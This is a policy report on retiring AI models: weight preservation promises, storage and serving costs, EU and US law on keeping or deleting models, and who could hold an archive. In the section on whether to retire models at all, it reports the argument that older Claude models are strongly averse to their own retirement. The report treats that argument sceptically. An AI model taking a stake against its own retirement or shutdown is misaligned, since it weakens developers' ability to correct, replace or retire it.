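Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, is still available after being retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published that February, says that all paying claude.ai users can still talk to it and that others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* calls this a special case, since Anthropic normally keeps a retired model's weights but closes public access.

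Anthropic chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users loved it. In its retirement interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

For researchers, the continued access is more useful than the newsletter. Someone with API access can give Opus 3 a test written in late 2026, more than two and a half years after the model's release. But Anthropic removed the temperature and top-p settings from the API version dated October 21, 2026, so a researcher repeating an old test at temperature 0 has to use an earlier version.

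Anthropic says it isn't committing to similar steps for every future model. It has since retired seven more models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Opus 3 announcement doesn't oblige it to keep any of them available.

### GPT-4 and the historians

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in spring 2025. On May 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a farewell post to the model that OpenAI would keep the weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future" (quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*).

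The post is decent evidence that OpenAI meant to keep GPT-4, but it gives no date or conditions and doesn't identify the historians or the model version. OpenAI's API offered at least five GPT-4 snapshots, dated from March 2023 to April 2024. Any of them might satisfy a historian, but rechecking METR's two GPT-4 results would require the March and November 2023 snapshots.

*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in its API on October 23, 2026. GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 were both scheduled for shutdown that day.

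OpenAI's formal policy is mostly about how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. The six-month minimum applies only to generally available models. Specialized variants get at least three months, and previews as little as two weeks. The specialized variants include the "chat" versions, which follow the models in ChatGPT and so are closest to what most of the public uses. OpenAI announced on May 8, 2026 that it would remove one chat version of GPT-5.2, and removed it on August 10. Customers' fine-tuned models also stop working when OpenAI withdraws the model they were built on.

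Unlike Anthropic's promise, OpenAI's policy offers the possibility of dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. OpenAI must therefore keep at least some retired models in working order for a while. The policy doesn't specify which models, for how long or at what price, and customers have to ask the sales team. The policy's overview doesn't mention whether OpenAI keeps the weights of models that nobody pays for.

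### The campaign for GPT-4o

Users have pressed OpenAI hardest over GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 launched in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Sources quotes a teacher in Texas who "cried pretty hard" over losing it and moved her chatbot companion's memories to Claude.

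Some business and university customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom assistants until April 3. The original snapshot, released on May 13, 2024, was due to leave the API on October 23. Digital Matters warns website owners in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that the rest of GPT-4o will follow on January 14, 2027. OpenAI explains in its help article on the retirement what happens to users' conversations and custom assistants, but not to the weights.

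A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, accepted that the model would be retired but asked whether OpenAI keeps the weights, even in cold storage, or deletes them. The user also asked whether OpenAI has any internal process for documenting how the model behaved.

Others want more, including a campaigner called BlueBeba. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal BlueBeba posted on October 7. BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and to publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI could keep the training data, training methods and internal tools private, which BlueBeba compares to sharing a cooked dish without the recipe. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI considers the model obsolete enough to retire but too valuable to ever release.

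OpenAI could consistently hold both views, because a model can be too old to sell and still reveal something about how its successors work. Mowshowitz makes this point about Claude, calling it unreasonable to ask for retired weights to be published, given the trade secrets involved. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let anyone retest it, and would probably add little danger now that much stronger models are free to download. The argument about danger would be much weaker for a 2026 model. OpenAI could more easily grant the forum user's request for an answer, which would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets.

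### Weights that are already public

xAI has published some of its old models. In March 2024 it released the raw base model of Grok-1, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*. A base model hasn't yet had the later training that makes it behave like an assistant. A tester can use this one to study what Grok-1 had learned, but not to find out which requests the chatbot would have refused.

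In 2025 xAI also released a later model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Elon Musk announced it as Grok 2.5, while the download page calls it Grok 2. The licence allows free research use but forbids using the model to train other large AI models. A tester would have to check whether this rules out methods such as training a second model on its answers. Musk also said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but Engadget advised readers to be sceptical of the date.

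Meta's Llama models are in a similar position. People who have downloaded them can keep them whether or not Meta does.

Google DeepMind's intentions for its closed models are harder to establish. In his essay on Anthropic's announcement, Mowshowitz, a well-informed observer, called the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs", but he could have missed an obscure statement by Google DeepMind, or it could have made one since.

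| Developer | What it has promised or published | For how long | Who may run it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promise to keep weights of public models and those in significant internal use, with a report on each deprecated model | At least the company's lifetime | Anthropic. For Opus 3, also paying users and approved API customers | No outside check in the promise |
| OpenAI | Altman's post about GPT-4 | Not stated | OpenAI. For some retired models, perhaps customers who buy dedicated capacity | No outside check in the post |
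| xAI | Published weights of the Grok-1 base model and Grok 2.5 | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence | Anyone can examine the files, but not confirm that xAI served the same ones |
| Meta | Published weights of Llama models | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence | Same as for xAI |
| Google DeepMind | No promise like Anthropic's that Mowshowitz knew of | Not known | Not known | Not known |

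### What storage costs

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 TB.

Three copies in different places take up 6 TB. Storage companies charge less when customers are willing to wait hours for their data, which suits an archive opened once a year. If this slower storage costs $1 per terabyte per month and ordinary storage costs $20, the three copies would cost $72 a year in slower storage or $1,440 in ordinary storage. Over thirty years at constant prices, that comes to about $2,200 or $43,000.

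*Proof of retention*, a LessWrong post, gives an estimate between these figures. It puts the cost of keeping a model of several terabytes, along with what is needed to run it, at a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. For a 6 TB model, that is about $4.60 per terabyte per month. The post says this total is well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model, which is true for any model that cost much more than $10 million to train.

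Storage would cost little even for a whole product line. Anthropic's list includes 20 retired snapshots. If each had a trillion weights, three copies of each would take up 120 TB and cost less than $30,000 a year at the higher price. Adding helpful-only versions, classifiers and fallback models might double or triple that.

These sums cover only disk space. Staff also have to guard the files, move them to new media and check that they still work, and their salaries could easily exceed the storage bill. Still, storage costs aren't a plausible reason for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing to delete a frontier model.

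### What running costs

To run the model, a company has to load all the weights into the memory of its chips. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but a different selection each time, so all of them have to be ready. The minimum number of chips is

n = N × b / M, rounded up,

where N is the number of weights, b the bytes per weight and M the memory of one chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so a trillion weights at two bytes each need 25 of them. Chips with 192 GB would reduce this to 11. Storing the weights in 4 bits would cut the number of H100s to seven, but might change the model's behaviour.

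Twenty-five H100s would have no memory left for conversations. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is four servers, or 32 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, running one copy of the model costs $96 an hour, about $16,000 a week or $840,000 a year. At these prices, running it for a week costs more than keeping it in slow storage for thirty years.

That explains why Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models. Suppose a company runs 100 busy copies of its newest model and also offers ten old models that each get one request a minute. The old models need at least ten more copies, which stand idle most of the time. Those ten copies use 320 chips, which cost $8.4 million a year. An eleventh old model would add another 32 chips, however few people used it. A company that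 wanted a spare copy of each old model in case of a fault would need twice as many chips for them.

Old models also take up engineers' time because changes to the serving software can affect them too, as the 2025 faults in Claude showed. Mowshowitz separates this upkeep from the cost of answering requests. To answer them, a company must either keep a copy of the model ready, which is expensive, or start one when someone asks, which is slow and also expensive. He accepts that both costs are real but says he can't estimate the cost of full service even to the nearest order of magnitude.

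Some commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, found the explanation unconvincing. One argued that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month should take negligible computing unless it is hard to install. Another asked how OpenAI managed to offer around 100 models in its API.

Both comments are compatible with Anthropic's claim. A developer can still afford to keep 100 models when each one adds to the cost, particularly if many are small, and OpenAI has since withdrawn dozens of them. The comment about monthly use matters more for archives, because Anthropic's claim is about serving the public at any hour, whereas testers can book a week in advance.

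### Should companies retire models at all?

Some critics think companies shouldn't close access to models. Starlight (2026) argues this in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of Anima Labs, a research lab founded by Antra Tessera and Janus, a well-known commentator on language models. The founders hadn't reviewed the essay before it appeared.

Starlight writes that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Newer models are much less averse, but Starlight suspects that this may also be a bad sign, because the models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. Starlight objects on practical as well as moral grounds, arguing that this treatment could make future models harder to align with human interests.

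The argument is hard to test if both aversion and its absence count as evidence of harm. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because a model's answers about retirement vary with the setting and developers can train models to answer differently.

Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't take the welfare argument seriously and describes current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", but is completely in favour of archiving weights. Mowshowitz takes model welfare more seriously, but thinks the other reasons for archiving are good whether or not models have interests. People who disagree about whether a model has interests can therefore still agree that its developer should keep it, and the case for retesting doesn't depend on model welfare either.

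Anima Labs also disputes the cost argument, replying that computing capacity can grow and shrink with demand and that most of the cost lies in maintaining the software. It argues that Anthropic wouldn't have to host old models itself, because cloud companies such as Amazon already serve Claude. They could store each old model as a ready-made package and start it when a customer paid for dedicated capacity. The lab also says that retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6 saved little because the model was still popular.

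Retiring a popular model frees few chips if its users switch to the successor, unless the successor runs more efficiently. The company still saves the upkeep and can share its spare capacity more efficiently. Retiring an unpopular model also frees the chips used by its idle copies. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. When chips are scarce, an idle copy costs the company whatever a newer model could have earned on the same chips.

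On-demand hosting would avoid most of the idle time. At the assumed rent, running the trillion-weight model for one week a year would cost about 2% as much as running it all year. But the arrangement would be cheap for the developer, not for the customer. If a cloud company rented dedicated capacity only by the month, a tester would pay nearly $70,000 even for three days of use. That price could suit a bank that depends on an old model, but not most university researchers.

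A ready-made package also works only while the cloud company has chips that can run it. After that, someone has to port the model and check the result, so the upkeep is no longer minimal. Each additional host gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Anima Labs is therefore probably right about the first few years after retirement, but too optimistic about the decades after that.

Cost is a reasonable explanation for why developers don't keep every model on public sale, but it doesn't explain why they can't give testers occasional access. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 3 and OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity suggest that developers can afford to provide some.

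### What the promises leave open

Anthropic promises to preserve model weights only for the company's lifetime. Mowshowitz considers this a risk and suggests that Anthropic could commit to handing the weights, if it closed, to someone else who would hold them until they were safe to release. The promise also doesn't define "lifetime". If another firm bought Anthropic and merged it into its own business, the buyer would be looking for things to cut and might argue that the promise had ended.

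Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is keeping its promise. The post *Proof of retention* points out that a developer could secretly delete a retired model, and proposes regular cryptographic proofs that the file still exists. An honest company could also lose a model by accident and have no reason to check until someone asks to run it. In 2032, for instance, it might discover that all three copies lack the same file.

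Stored weights that nobody may run also don't help researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, and presents preservation as one way to reduce the problem. But a biomedical team whose published results depend on Claude Sonnet 3.7 can't reproduce those results today, even if the weights are intact.

A developer could do much better than this by opening each retired model to vetted testers, rather than the public, for one week a year, running the models one after another on the same 32 chips. If Anthropic's 20 retired snapshots have a trillion weights each, the chips would cost about $320,000 a year at the rent assumed here. That is less than half of what it costs to keep one model of that size running all year, though the engineers who kept the old software working would probably cost more than the chips.

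## Does the law require models to be kept, or to be deleted?

The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois wouldn't stop a developer from deleting a model the day after withdrawing it. They require developers to keep documents about their models, sometimes for ten years, but not the weights. A lawsuit can force a company to keep a model until the case ends, while consumer, privacy and copyright law can sometimes force a company to delete one.

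### What developers must keep

| Law or code | What the developer must keep | For how long | In force on December 6, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical and quality documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No, starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Usually at least six months | No, same dates |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release | Yes, for developers that follow the Code |
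| EU Code of Practice | Records of serious incidents | At least five years | Yes, for developers that follow the Code |
| California SB 53 | Full text of published documents that the developer redacted | Five years | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Five years | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Full text of yearly audit reports | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | No, audits start in 2028 |

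High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The ten-year rule for their documents is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, and the rule for their logs is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

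The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Developers can meet these rules by following a Code of Practice or by showing in another way that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its safety tests and their results, its safeguards, and how it fits into the products built on it (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The transparency chapter also requires developers to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for at least ten years (A&O Shearman, *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*).

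Article 54 of the Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, even if the developer doesn't follow the Code. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years.

These documents would help someone restore a model, but they couldn't replace the archive. Before release, a developer following the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt, which is more than most developers publish. The developer must update the report after changes that matter to safety, but not after every edit to the prompt. A description of the software is also much less useful than the software itself.

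The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs, five random samples would have only about a 41% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the Code doesn't clearly require developers to keep every transcript in case the Office asks years later.

Samwald and colleagues write that information about the lead-up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. They propose requiring developers to record relevant information in advance. These records would help with an incident like the one at AISI, but investigators there also had to run the model again to test their explanation.

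The Code gives developers a small incentive to delete retired models. They must protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them, so a company that keeps a retired model must also keep paying to secure it. The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The original GPT-4 would almost certainly qualify for the exemption today, and many 2026 models probably will within a few years. The burden is therefore heaviest in the first years after retirement, when a company might be deciding whether to keep the model.

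The Code also comes close to requiring developers to retest models. A developer must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because testing methods have improved significantly. But the Code doesn't make clear whether this requirement continues after the developer withdraws the model. Its rule on free access for outside evaluators is clearer, because it refers to versions "made available on the market". The best time for outsiders to record results for an archive is therefore before retirement, when those evaluators can also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

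### A test that others can repeat

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require nearly the same documents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. A developer can black out trade secrets and security details, but must then keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks and reports as identical.

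An earlier version of New York's bill, Senate Bill S6953-A, would have gone further. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

The transparency rules in New York's amended RAISE Act require summaries of a large developer's risk assessments and their results, but not records that would let others repeat the tests. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with a new one. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* (2026) reports that the Act entered into force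 on March 19 with a grace period, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the current text.

The dropped rule would have been useful even after a model was gone. A later tester could have learned, for example, that the developer gave the model ten tries at a task instead of 500, or used a poor scaffold. The tester could also have run the same test on newer models and compared their scores with the old one. But without the model, nobody could have checked the old score or looked for abilities that the first test missed.

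Two definitions in the amended New York law affect archives. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer could let testers run a helpful-only version of a retired model without having to publish a new report on it. The definition of "catastrophic risk" includes risk from storing a frontier model, so a developer can't leave a dangerous retired model out of its risk framework just because customers no longer use it.

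The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a retest in 2030 found a danger, whether the exception applies could depend on whether methods available at release would have found it too. Without the model, the state would have to argue from surviving records.

New York could learn more about retired models without passing another law. Morrison Foerster reports that the state's new oversight office can impose additional reporting or publication requirements, so the office could probably ask large developers each year which retired models they still have. It is less clear whether the office could require developers to keep them.

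Illinois instead requires yearly independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law, on its internal controls and on the audit's methods. Keeping that report for five years after deployment ends will help investigators find out what the company did, but not what the model could do, unless the auditor tested that.

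### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can test a general-purpose model itself under the Commission's *Article 92*. It can do this to investigate serious risks across the EU, or when the documents it has aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

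*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, allows the European Commission to ask for API access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and set minimum speeds so that the tests don't take too long. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the Commission's activity.

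This is nearly everything a later tester would want, and the rules don't limit it to models still on sale. But they don't require a developer to keep a model in case the Commission asks for it. A company that had deleted the model before any request could truthfully say it had nothing to provide. A company that deleted it after receiving a request would risk a fine for failing to give access.

The Commission's time limits for imposing fines are much longer than the life of a typical model. It generally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. A request for access to test the model restarts the five-year period, though the total normally can't exceed ten years. Suppose a developer that follows the Code releases a model in October 2026 and withdraws it that December, ending a violation. The Commission can fine the developer until December 2031, or until December 2036 if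 it keeps restarting the five-year period. The developer must keep the documents until October 2036 but could delete the weights in January 2027.

The Commission might be able to prevent a model's deletion in an urgent case. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market, but the wording could perhaps cover an order not to delete one. Such an order would help only if someone already suspected the danger.

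### Evidence for a lawsuit

American law requires a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, including electronic files, and a court can punish it for failing to do so. The best-known example involving AI concerns ChatGPT's outputs rather than the model itself.

On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, and the judge refused to reconsider it three days later (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). It applied only to future deletions.

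Law360's *OpenAI* gives part of the judge's reasoning. OpenAI had offered a sample of the remaining logs, but she thought the deleted ones might be different. For example, a user who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might have heard about the lawsuit and deleted the conversation. OpenAI also hadn't answered her question from January about what it could do to preserve the data.

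OpenAI objected in June. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), it called the order sweeping and unprecedented, and argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users by overriding their choice to delete conversations. It also argued that the publishers had no evidence to justify such a broad order. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had been infringing copyright.

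The order ended by agreement in October 2025, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports. OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted logs, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

A similar order for a model would be much easier to defend, because it would cover one existing set of files instead of a growing record of people's private conversations. Storing those files would also be cheap. The privacy objection would still apply if the plaintiffs wanted real users' logs and memories to restore the whole product.

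The lawsuits over GPT-4o are the obvious place to look for a court order to keep a model. Futurism reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o while facing lawsuits over harm to users, including several that accused the company of causing deaths. There doesn't seem to be a public order requiring OpenAI to keep the model itself, though lawyers may have asked for this privately or in a filing that attracted no attention. OpenAI may also be keeping the model because of its general duty to preserve evidence.

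A saved conversation shows what GPT-4o told one person. An expert with access to the model could repeat that conversation 1,000 times to find out whether the answer was a rare accident or the model's usual behaviour, and whether an earlier version would have answered differently. The plaintiffs would need to ask for the exact version the user talked to, along with the system prompt from that date and any notes ChatGPT had saved about the user.

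Even a well-written court order requires the company to keep the model only until the case settles. Judges also tend to limit orders to what is relevant to the dispute, which wouldn't include preserving the model's hacking skills.

### Ten years of product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may do more to make developers keep their models. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. Models already on the market by then will remain under the old rules from 1985.

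Someone injured by a defective product generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An AI product released in January 2027 could therefore be the subject of a lawsuit in 2036, long after its developer had withdrawn it.

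If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Access to a stored model could count as evidence, although courts haven't yet had a chance to decide this under the new rules.

The directive doesn't say that a manufacturer must keep the product for ten years. A company that had deleted its model in the ordinary course of business would have no model to disclose, so the presumption might not apply. But deletion would still be risky, because a court can also presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

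The developer might also need the model to defend itself. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it controlled the product. A developer could support this defence by repeating the old tests on the stored model and showing that only a method invented later reveals the fault. Without the model, it would have to rely on its old test reports.

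The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A bank that lost money through Tallow's fake invoices would have to rely on other law.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly required companies to delete models built from data they had collected or used improperly. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures from its photo storage app to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms, as well as the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that one of its apps had collected from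 children without proper parental consent.

The 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the most worrying for an archive. Rite Aid had to delete the images from its face recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Under similar terms, giving a model to an outside archive wouldn't protect it from deletion.

None of these companies had built a frontier model. The FTC might hesitate to require the deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, particularly if the improper data made up a tiny part of the training set. But a retired model is much easier to give up in a settlement, because the developer loses no revenue and the FTC still gets a deletion to announce.

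These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have used. Letting someone else keep a sealed copy of the model would mostly preserve that purpose, as long as the developer couldn't use it and testers could use it only to look for dangers. To keep such a copy, an archive would need the FTC to write an exception into each order, or Congress to create a general one. An exception would be harder to justify for a face recognition model trained on children's photographs, where keeping the model may itself be the harm, than for a language model trained on trillions of words that included a few improperly collected documents.

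### Personal data in the weights

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. This right can apply to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data as such. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous and that each model must be assessed individually. The Board also said that an authority could in some cases order a developer to delete a model that was trained unlawfully.

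Removing one person's data from a model's weights is difficult. A developer can delete a name from a database without changing the other entries, but information in a model is spread across many weights, and further training to remove it may affect other behaviour. The retrained model would also be a different snapshot with a different hash. An archive would do better to keep the original weights and add a filter that blocks answers about the person. Testers could leave the filter on unless they needed to study the blocked information.

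The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions that could help an archive keep models. A person can't insist on erasure if the data is needed for a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research or archiving in the public interest and suitable safeguards are in place. But the archiving exception is meant for bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of public interest. A developer that keeps old models on its own initiative probably doesn't qualify, so an archive that wanted to use this exception would need a law giving it the duty to preserve them.

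The research exception is easier to qualify for, but it suits a planned study of GPT-4o better than storing every model for decades in case a useful test comes along. White & Case reports that EU lawmakers are still negotiating changes to the GDPR. Those changes could clarify whether the exception covers such long-term storage.

### Do weights contain copies of songs and photographs?

In November 2025, two courts gave different answers to whether a model trained on copyrighted work is itself an infringing copy. On November 4, the High Court in London ruled on a case brought by Getty Images, which licenses photographs, against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that the training happened in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had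 brought into the country. The judge disagreed, because the weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs.

A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The court decided that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, and that their presence in the models was itself a reproduction. It also decided that the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers analyse works automatically, didn't cover that reproduction.

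The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because they involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence about what the models could reproduce. A model may have memorized a famous chorus word for word but kept no recoverable trace of an ordinary photograph. Neither ruling was final, since the Munich decision was open to appeal and the High Court gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

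If the London ruling stands, an archive could hold a model like Stable Diffusion in Britain without possessing infringing copies of Getty's photographs. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, an archive in Germany could infringe copyright just by storing a model that has memorized song lyrics. Each backup would be another copy, as would the model file a developer sent to an outside custodian. An output filter that blocked the lyrics wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the court objected to their presence in the weights as well as in the answers.

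EU law lets libraries, museums and archives copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them. A developer isn't any of these, and a model that an escrow agent holds under contract might not count as part of a permanent collection. A model archive would need an exception that covers storing the weights, copying them to new media and newer formats, transferring them to a custodian, and running them for approved tests. Songwriters would have less reason to oppose this exception if it banned commercial use and required testers to keep any lyrics they came across private.

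Without an exception, what an archive may keep could depend on where it is located. GPT-4o is the clearest example, since families suing OpenAI in the United States may need the same model that the court in Munich found had infringed songwriters' rights. Copyright law applies country by country, so OpenAI could probably keep a sealed copy in the United States for the American cases even if it had to remove every copy from Germany.

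## Who could hold the archive, and how would it be kept from theft?

The choice of custodian affects how easily a thief could reach a stored model, who may test it, and whether anyone will still be looking after it in thirty years. The custodian's location also determines which copyright and privacy laws apply. The developer is the obvious candidate because it already has the weights and knows how to run them. Any other custodian would need its own copy, which would give thieves a second target. But the developer also has the most to lose from an embarrassing retest.

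### Who would pay, and why would a developer agree?

In a 2024 paper calling for new ways to withdraw commercial models, Johnson and Obradovich suggested that developers could run an old model on request. Those requesting it would pay for access and monitoring, and the price would probably discourage anyone without a good reason. Alternatively, a public body or another third party could host old models for several companies and spread the cost. They also wanted to protect developers from penalties for keeping outdated models accessible.

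The essay at vale.rocks calls these suggestions reasonable but unrealistic. It says developers have no incentive to take part, since old models can embarrass them, and lawmakers are unlikely to help, partly because many early models lack proper safeguards and can produce illegal content. It also says demand is unlikely ever to be high enough to support a shared host. Fees would exclude people who couldn't afford them, and a company could turn away someone it disliked, such as a journalist working on an exposé.

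The point about demand is a strong objection to a business that sells access to old models, but a weaker one to an archive for safety tests, which needs only a few good testers and someone to pay for them. At the rent assumed earlier, a government could easily afford to rent the chips for a few week-long tests a year.

A shared host could save money by running different companies' models on the same chips in turn. But the companies write their software for different chips, so the host would have to own several kinds of chip or port some of the models, which would reduce the saving.

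The point about incentives is harder to answer, because public money doesn't give a developer a reason to hand over a model that might embarrass it. Protection from some penalties would help. Lawmakers could safely promise not to punish a developer for storing a model with weak safeguards or letting vetted testers run it. But they shouldn't promise immunity for whatever the testers find, because a developer that misled the public in 2026 should still have to answer for it in 2030. Without that immunity, a voluntary archive will probably attract the models whose developers have least to hide. Getting the others would take a law, or a large customer, such as a government, that makes depositing the model a condition of its contract.

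### The candidates

Government institutes already have some of the necessary skills. The UK's AISI tests closed models and has replayed an incident, so it could make good use of an archive. But a government may change an institute's priorities. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government might also want a stored model for itself, because its intelligence agencies would be interested in one that is good at breaking into networks.

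National laboratories have better guards and bigger computers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at three US laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. This shows that a developer can be willing to put a valuable closed model on government premises. It is only a partial precedent, because this was a current model for the scientists' own research, not a retired one for outsiders to search for faults. Foreign or university testers would also find it awkward to visit a site that does secret weapons work.

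Escrow companies hold things for two parties and hand them over under agreed conditions. Many already keep the source code of business software, so that a customer can get it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under a similar contract, an escrow company could release a model to testers if the model's developer shut down or broke a promise to allow tests. The company would know how to guard the disks, but it probably couldn't run a frontier model. It also works for whoever pays it, and the contract has to specify who would pay if the developer stopped.

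A new foundation could put testing first. Anima Labs, which argues against retiring models at all, and a group called Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help form a foundation for preserving models. It could take over some of the work from developers and would be independent of them, though founders who want old models to stay in use may favour wider access than a security officer would like. The foundation would also need $125 million to start with if guards, engineers and chips cost $5 million a year and it spent 4% of its endowment annually.

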